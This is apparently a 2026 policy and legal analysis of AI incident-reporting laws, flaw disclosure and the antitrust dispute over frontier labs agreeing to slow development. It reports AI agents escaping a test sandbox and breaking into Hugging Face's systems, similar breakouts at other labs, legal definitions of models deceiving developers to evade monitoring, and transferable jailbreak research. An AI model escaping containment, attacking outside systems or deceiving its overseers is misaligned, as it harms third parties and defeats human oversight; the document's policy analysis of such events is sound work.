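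OpenAI was already planning the industry standards body with Google and Anthropic. According to Business Today, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the companies would have to create the body without relying on the US government to lead. His position is compatible with the call for American leadership if the companies write the standards first and the government promotes them abroad later. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to work together on safety.

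Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay on pacing that the companies' calls for safety coordination looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme. He argued that it would let "market-dominant" companies define the safety rules for everyone. Other critics fear that the body will leave out developers of open models. Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, but he evidently doesn't object to every common standard, since Cohere signed the EU code.

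The companies can reply that few others know how to test the most capable models, much as the Commission defends industry's role in Europe. Their expertise justifies giving them seats on the technical committees, but is a weaker argument for letting three competitors control the final vote. Lehane may be right that they need no waiver to publish a shared test. The legal risk would be higher if they agreed not to release models that failed it, or if cloud providers and large customers refused models without the body's approval. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues for treating professional standards more leniently, but this would not help the companies much because the argument depends on a professional body issuing the standards.

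The details of membership and voting are not yet public. If only the three founders could vote, the body would probably not qualify for the limit on damages, because it would lack a balance of interests. Giving smaller developers, open-model developers and customers real votes and a right of appeal would strengthen its claim to legal protection and answer much of Gomez's criticism. It would also slow agreement, as the European committee has found.

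## Duties to report incidents and ways to disclose flaws, 2025 to 2026

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require AI developers to notify an authority after a serious incident. The American laws set a high threshold for reporting, and the best-known AI incident of 2026 apparently fell below it. Disclosure of flaws that haven't yet caused an incident still depends mostly on custom between the people who find them and the companies that can fix them.

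### The laws compared

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed on 6 July. Both newer laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it means any of the following:

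- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke this behaviour.

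A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
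|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Act since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| **Who reports** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk; the code's deadlines apply to its signatories |
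| **What counts** | A critical safety incident | The same | The same | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches |
| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
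| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may pass reports to other agencies | The same | The same | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
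| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The New York rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and *S. 8828*, the bill that enacted it. For Illinois, the table follows the version the state Senate passed, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the same reporting deadline and recipients for the signed law. Many duties in Illinois begin only in 2028, but the Senate's version did not delay the start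 of incident reporting.

The state laws require every developer above the computing threshold to report incidents, but the states can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with less revenue that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

State reports can be very short. The developer gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, and describes it briefly and plainly. In California and New York, the developer also states whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Signatories of the EU code have to follow up their initial report, normally with updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

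### Proposed federal duties

Congress has not created a general duty to report frontier AI incidents. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents, plan for severe risks and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December. Congress does not appear to have passed the Act.

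The bill grew out of a larger draft that would also bar states from regulating how developers build models. This pre-emption would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and states could still regulate how people use AI. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The effect on the public would depend on details such as how federal law defined an incident. If Congress copied the states' definition, developers would file fewer reports, but the government would not learn much more than it does now. If pre-emption began before the federal reporting duty did, developers would temporarily have no duty to report.

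The states have already provided a less drastic way to avoid duplication. California and New York may let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. There is currently no federal reporting rule, so developers cannot yet use these options.

A narrower Senate bill, S. 5601, would work through military contracts. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 29 September, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it covers companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts for AI and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would report known or suspected theft, sabotage,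 espionage and unauthorised access affecting their models. They would have to report anything that posed an acute national security risk to the department within 72 hours, and the department would have seven days to tell the armed services committees of both houses.

Under S. 5601, developers must report the theft of a model even if nobody has been hurt, which the state laws do not require. This makes sense when the customer may depend on the model in a war. But the bill could leave out developers without large military business.

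### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without saying who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Three of its four categories of reportable incident require harm that did not occur. The law excludes evaluations designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

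Arnold and Llerena (2026) are more cautious in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think the incident arguably falls outside the exclusion but doubt that it meets the rest of the definition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available to complete the task. It is hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

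The state's Office of Emergency Services, which would have received the report, agreed with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. No court appears to have ruled on the question. New York and Illinois will use the same definition from January, so a similar incident in 2027 would probably raise the same doubts in all three states.

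The duty to report is clearer under EU law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable and note that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. OpenAI has signed the code, which requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on the day of its announcement, its first report was due by 26 July, a week before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

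Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may not be reportable even in the EU. Unreleased models are one possible gap, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market. OpenAI's test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and a more capable unreleased one. If the unreleased model had acted alone, it would be less certain that the Act applied.

None of these AI laws required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face about the incident, so Hugging Face depended on OpenAI contacting it voluntarily. OpenAI said it had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities, and worked with Hugging Face on a fuller account. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, travelled to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives. He then publicly asked for complete records so that independent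 researchers could investigate. OpenAI promised a technical report, and the company and a group of outside investigators eventually made the details public.

This produced far more information than California's short form would have. But Delangue had to ask in public for the records of an attack on his own company, and OpenAI decided what to hand over and when.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether the public would have heard of these cases if OpenAI had kept quiet. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

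Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no one is injured, as well as events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. They also want agencies to have the power to ask follow-up questions, such as how long the developer took to notice the problem. There are few frontier developers, so the Frontier Model Forum's objection to broad definitions is weaker than it would be if thousands of companies sent reports. If ten developers each sent one short report a week, the agency would receive 520 a year, which a small team could read.

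### How coordinated disclosure works

Most flaws never cause a reportable incident. The usual way to handle them is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice from software security in which the person who finds a flaw gives the company time to fix it before telling the public. For example, a researcher who discovers that a chatbot made by the fictional developer Alder sometimes reveals other customers' messages would tell Alder and give it time to fix the flaw before publishing the finding.

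1. She collects just enough evidence to demonstrate the flaw, then stops testing.
2. She privately sends Alder's security team a description and the steps needed to reproduce the problem.
3. Alder confirms receipt, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. They agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45.
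5. Alder repairs the flaw, and the researcher checks that the repair works.
6. Both publish. For ordinary software, the notice usually carries a number from a public catalogue, so that everyone can tell which flaw it concerns.

The deadline gives Alder a reason to act, because the researcher can publish even if the company has done nothing. If Alder ignores her, she can ask the CERT Coordination Center to contact the company for her.

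AI researchers have used this procedure successfully. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, on 28 November, 90 days later.

### One flaw in many models

The procedure is harder to follow when a flaw affects several developers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues searched for text that would defeat the safeguards of openly available models. Some of the text they found also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. A researcher who finds such a flaw must decide whom to tell, and each additional recipient could leak it.

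Suppose each developer has a 97% chance of keeping a flaw secret until publication, and that leaks are independent of each other. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.97⁶, or about 83%, if six developers are told, and 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, if thirty are. But if only six of the thirty are told, the other 24 learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

Developers also need different amounts of time to repair a flaw. If Alder publishes its repair after two weeks, attackers may use it to work out how to attack its rival Birch, which needs two months. If everyone waits for Birch, Alder's customers go uninformed for longer than necessary. Many flaws in AI models have no complete repair. A developer can train the model to refuse one form of a request, or add a filter, but a slightly different form may still work. Developers of downloadable models can publish a safer version but cannot make people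 stop using the old one.

The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown showed how difficult coordinated disclosure can be, even for experienced companies. Google's researchers told chip makers about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. The news came out six days early, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws from the public reports.

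The Frontier Model Forum's agreement provides a channel for such warnings, but it appears to serve only the Forum's six members. A university researcher would still have to contact each developer separately.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test a commercial model may break its terms of service, because showing that a safeguard fails often means asking the model for something the terms forbid. The company can close their accounts and, in principle, sue them. US computer crime law forbids access without authorisation, though the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind private companies, and it is unclear whether it covers research into problems such as bias, which may have nothing to do with security.

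In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts for this work. The promise not to suspend accounts may matter more in practice, since a researcher who loses access can't finish the work even if nobody sues.

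A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. It could ask researchers to register in advance, but if the company alone decides who qualifies, it can exclude its critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other independent bodies handle part of the selection. Even then, the company's promise of protection would not stop a customer from suing a researcher who exposed that customer's data.

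The EU code gives independent evaluators some protection by banning retaliation against them. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to California, but it protects only certain employees of developers from retaliation. An outsider who reports Alder has no protection from a lawsuit under SB 53.

A later paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), proposes a standard form for flaw reports and a shared centre that would pass them to every affected developer. The form would identify the system and version, describe the flaw, and explain how to reproduce it. A researcher could write one report instead of a separate one for each developer, and the centre could notice when several people had found the same flaw. The centre would need very good security because it would hold many working attacks. It would also have to decide which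 developers to trust with those attacks, including whether to trust any in China.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not name the algorithms or explain the methods. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

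No incident law required this disclosure, since nobody is known to have exploited the weaknesses. Ordinary coordinated disclosure would have been difficult because thousands of organisations may use the same algorithm. They can't repair its mathematics, so they have to replace it, which may take years. Publishing the method after 90 days could leave most of them exposed.

Telling the government first let it warn the users with the most to lose. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

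According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had limited who could access the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

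The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts that disclosure should be careful but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The announcement supports her argument, since two companies found weaknesses independently. Others with similar models may soon do the same.

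In the 1970s, IBM researchers working on a US encryption standard found a powerful new method of attack. They strengthened the standard against it and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. Such a long delay looks very unlikely today because discoveries are easier to repeat.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. It may want to repair a weakness at home and exploit the same weakness abroad. No public evidence shows that it plans to do so here, but independent cryptographers currently cannot check the scale of the problem or the proposed response. The companies could reduce this difficulty by giving the details to a small international group of experts and setting a date for publishing the names of the algorithms, while holding back the methods for longer.

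### Under-reporting

Nobody knows how many AI incidents go unreported. California's first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed, is due by 1 January 2027. New York's first is due in 2028, and the Illinois Senate's version set a date of 2029. A summary with no incidents would be hard to interpret, because the reporting threshold is so high that there might be none to report even if every developer complied fully.

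The duties also apply only once a developer discovers an incident. A company with poor monitoring will have less to report than a careful one, and may look safer. California and New York partly address this by requiring large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But Arnold and Llerena point out that companies have an incentive to skip assessments if these trigger reports and the law sets no minimum standard for them. Protection for employees who report violations may help more, because employees are often the only people who know what a company has left out.

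Aviation has had some success in getting people to report near-misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. It would be easier to offer frontier AI developers a similar waiver than the same anonymity, because there are so few of them that a technical description could reveal the sender.

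### Duplicate reports

Suppose Alder learns at noon on 1 March 2027 that its model has carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, causing $2 billion of damage in America and Europe. Alder must notify New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March, and California by 16 March. If it has signed the EU code, it must also notify the AI Office by 6 March, or by 3 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It would then have to write to five offices, because Illinois has two recipients, and S. 5601 could add the Defense Department.

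California's longer deadline is of little use to a company operating in all these places, since Alder must describe the incident to New York twelve days earlier. Writing five short reports is a small burden compared with the damage. The greater danger is that Alder's understanding changes between reports, and officials in different places then act on different accounts. A single shared form, which Alder could update for everyone at once, would solve most of this problem without Congress having to abolish the state laws.

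The Frontier Model Forum's criticism of short deadlines applies only weakly to the state laws, because they require only a few facts and let developers amend their reports. The EU code requires more detail but spreads it over several reports.

### Could a report end up in court?

The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but a court can still order a company to hand over its copy. People injured by Alder's model can't sue under the New York law, and the Illinois Senate's version also ruled this out. They can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a report in which Alder said it had seen the problem before would be valuable evidence. In Illinois, the attorney general both receives the reports and decides whether to seek a penalty.

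The risk gives company lawyers a reason to read the definition narrowly and to write as little as possible. Congress addressed a similar worry in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under that law, a plaintiff can't obtain a company's compulsory report or use it as evidence, but can still obtain the underlying facts from server logs, emails and witnesses. The same rule for AI incidents would let Alder describe a failure candidly to the state without its report being used against it in court, and victims would keep most of the evidence they have now.

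## The 2026 dispute over agreements to slow AI development

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 led to calls for slower development and better reporting. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that frontier developers coordinate to slow the improvement of their models. The heads of three rival companies expressed support the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies, alleging an illegal agreement. Courts have rarely accepted public safety as a justification for competitors agreeing to compete less.

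### From a conditional offer to a public plan

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause AI development even if its rivals kept going. By late June it had said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It said this in an essay on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design and build their own successors. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

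Anthropic thought a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking every developer to stop its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could attack targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models become that powerful could greatly reduce the danger.

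He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The antitrust dispute is about coordination between developers. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that this coordination could cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He recognised that some of this would be legally difficult. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

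Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of entities control the technology, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

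On 13 September Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Two days later his colleague Chris Lehane disclosed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and said that these talks needed no waiver. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broad agreement to slow or halt development. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore disagree less than it seems, since Amodei wanted legal protection for agreements on the pace of development, and Lehane did not claim to be negotiating such an agreement.

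### Four arrangements under antitrust law

A court would first have to decide whether an arrangement is a bare restriction on output, which is per se illegal, or part of a legitimate collaboration, which it would judge by the rule of reason. The table applies this distinction to two invented developers, Alder and Birch. No court appears to have ruled on any of these arrangements for AI, so the last column is a prediction.

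| Arrangement | What it restricts | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down alone | Alder's own models | No case under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because there is no agreement |
| Both use the same safety tests, but each sets its own release dates | Nothing directly | Legitimate collaboration, judged by the rule of reason |
| Neither continues with a model that reaches a dangerous capability until it passes agreed tests | Models that fail the tests | Uncertain, and dependent on the details |
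| Neither exceeds an agreed limit on training compute | Every large model, safe or not | Probably a bare output restriction |

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. It moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A company can announce such a delay publicly. The legal risk starts when it offers to slow down on condition that its rivals do the same, because the rivals can accept the offer. Anthropic made such an offer in the summer, and the condition would also have protected its market position.

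If Alder and Birch share only safety tests, they still compete to build the best model and release it first. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow capability development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second promise much more favourably. The companies would still have to keep release dates and unreleased results out of their discussions, or let an independent tester handle them.

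**A shared capability checkpoint.** Suppose Alder and Birch agree that any model able to break into a certain share of test systems by itself must pass specified safety tests before further training or release. The agreement resembles an ordinary product standard, since a company that solves the safety problem quickly can move ahead quickly. But it also keeps some products off the market. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas companies refused to supply gas for heaters that a trade association had not approved. The association said it tested for safety, among other things, but a rejected manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer pursue a per se claim.

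Later decisions have made courts less willing to condemn such arrangements automatically. A checkpoint would be easier to defend if the tests were objective, any developer could take them, each company could choose its own way to pass, and a failed test stopped only the model that failed. Under Alaga and Schuett's pause scheme, a failure would also stop similar models at other companies. Felstead considers their version with a shared auditor more defensible than a direct agreement, but notes that one company's failure would still reduce another's output.

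**A limit on training compute** would restrict Birch even if Birch had solved every safety problem, so the limit is hard to present as a product standard. Chip makers and data centre operators might also sue, because their customers would be agreeing to buy less from them.

The companies could reply that they would still compete to get more from the same computing power. Suppose they limit each training run to 10²⁷ operations, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained at the limit would match one that would have needed 8 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. This makes the limit look less like a freeze on competition, but it also weakens the safety argument for having one. Amodei himself concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

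A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it in detail, notify one another, allow inspections and punish cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Agreements to hold back technology have led to antitrust cases before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how thoroughly their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protected the public, AI developers would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. Still, the European case shows that an agreement about technical development can be a cartel even if nobody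 discusses prices. An American waiver would not protect AI developers from the Commission.

### Why public safety is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an engineers' association that forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

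The Court did not deny that bad engineering can kill people, but it reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, expecting it to improve safety as well as price. Judges could not reopen that choice for one industry. Defendants therefore cannot argue that competition makes their work less safe, even under the rule of reason, where a court considers benefits to competition. Alder and Birch would have much the same problem if they argued that competition forces them to test less thoroughly.

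*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the city paid to defend people too poor to hire their own. About a hundred of them refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within about two weeks. Better pay might have improved the defence their clients received. The Court was willing to assume that the cause was worthwhile, but still held the boycott per se illegal. It compared per se rules to speed limits, which apply even when a driver endangers nobody.

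The lawyers also claimed that the boycott was political speech. The Court replied that they could lobby the city for higher fees, but could not jointly refuse to work until the city raised them. By the same logic, AI developers may jointly ask Congress to slow the industry down, but may not agree to stop work until Congress acts.

These old precedents are still influential. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Supreme Court cited both when it rejected the argument that college sports should be treated more leniently because of their social aims.

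### The best arguments for the companies

The companies could argue that frontier AI differs from the engineers' case because of who is at risk. A customer choosing between two chatbots has little reason to consider whether one increases the danger of a pandemic, so competition may not reward the safer company. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who never dealt with the developer. But people who cross a bridge did not choose its engineer either, and the Court still rejected the engineers' defence. The companies would have to persuade the Court that the scale of the danger makes a legal difference.

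A more promising argument is that a safety agreement can promote competition, as the Court accepted in the engineers' case that ethical rules may sometimes do. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court refused to condemn a professional body's limits on advertising without a fuller study of their effects, partly because patients struggle to judge the quality of dental work. Customers find it at least as hard to judge whether an AI model is safe. A shared checkpoint could give them reliable information and let companies compete to pass it first. This argument would do little to defend a limit on training compute, which gives customers no information about any particular model.

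The companies could also argue that a short delay increases output in the long run. Suppose a disaster would shut the industry down for ten years, and a three-month delay makes that disaster five percentage points less likely. The delay would save an expected six months of output (5% of 120 months), twice the output lost. These figures are invented, and the companies would need evidence for real ones. But this defence at least deals with effects on the market, so it does not depend on competition being bad.

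Frontier AI may also be unusual enough that a court would not apply the per se rule, since judges prefer to apply it to arrangements they know well. This argument would help most in defending a checkpoint.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). No ruling appears to have been made public by early December.

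The plaintiffs allege an agreement to improve competing products more slowly. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They trace the coordination's beginnings to the July statement in which employees of several developers described the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. As Huamani notes, that statement called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

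The complaint relies on named executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that OpenAI's decision not to wait shows intent. The companies could answer that asking whether something is legal is ordinary caution. Amodei's request would also make little sense if he thought he had already made a secret or binding agreement.

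According to Stan, the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, has warned that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private agreements. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. This avoids an obvious defence, since courts generally protect joint requests for legislation from antitrust claims.

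### What the plaintiffs must prove

Companies that behave alike do not necessarily have an **agreement**. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territory. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. Under that decision, the Buist plaintiffs must describe facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand internal documents.

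Their best precedent may be *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to set minimum ticket prices and other terms for competing cinemas. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. The distributors largely did what the chain asked, and the Court allowed a judge to infer an agreement without evidence that they had spoken to one another. Amodei's essay was also an invitation, and every recipient knew the others had read it.

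But the distributors had changed how they did business. Agreeing with Amodei about a danger is different from promising to act on it, and Altman's clearest promise was to do the same as Anthropic on outside evaluators. Musk's three words contain no promise, and Lehane did not name SpaceXAI as taking part in the talks, so the published evidence against that company looks weakest.

The plaintiffs can use the theory of an AI race to strengthen their case, because courts are more willing to infer an agreement from conduct that would hurt a company if it acted alone. If slowing alone means losing customers, as the employees' statement suggests, a company that slows may be relying on its rivals to do the same. The companies can reply that the Hugging Face incident gave each of them an independent reason for caution. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks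 by the time Altman responded to the essay. The plaintiffs would presumably answer that the companies had also started talks by then.

The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. Private plaintiffs cannot, so those in Buist need to show an actual agreement. In 2006 the FTC brought an invitation-to-collude case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe how a price war with its main rival could end. Unlike him, Amodei openly asked the government in his essay to permit the coordination.

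**Harm to customers.** Under the per se rule, the plaintiffs would not have to prove harm to the market as a whole, but they must still show that they lost money themselves. They argue that subscribers are getting less for their money because the products will improve more slowly. If faster progress would have made a $20 monthly subscription worth $22, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million over six months, which trebling would raise to $360 million.

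Such figures would be hard to establish. An expert would have to estimate how capable each model would have become without the agreement, and how much customers would have valued the difference. A slower schedule might also have made the product more reliable. The plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay, which left almost no time for losses to build up. They have a better chance of getting an injunction, because the law allows one against threatened harm.

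If the court applied the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would first have to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies could then offer a justification that antitrust law recognises, and the plaintiffs could try to show that a less restrictive arrangement, such as shared tests with separate release dates, would have worked as well.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

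Supporters of a waiver, or of a law that binds everyone, doubt that companies can slow down enough by themselves. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that each week of delay lets rivals attract customers, investors and researchers with a better model. She accepts that OpenAI's pause was expensive and admirable. But the testers who then examined Astra told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, and the company released it anyway.

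Anthropic's plans offer some support for this view. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build future ones. InfoCom reports that Anthropic intends to try a 14-day wait on its own. The company may be starting with a small experiment, but it has an obvious reason to accept a longer delay only if its competitors must do the same.

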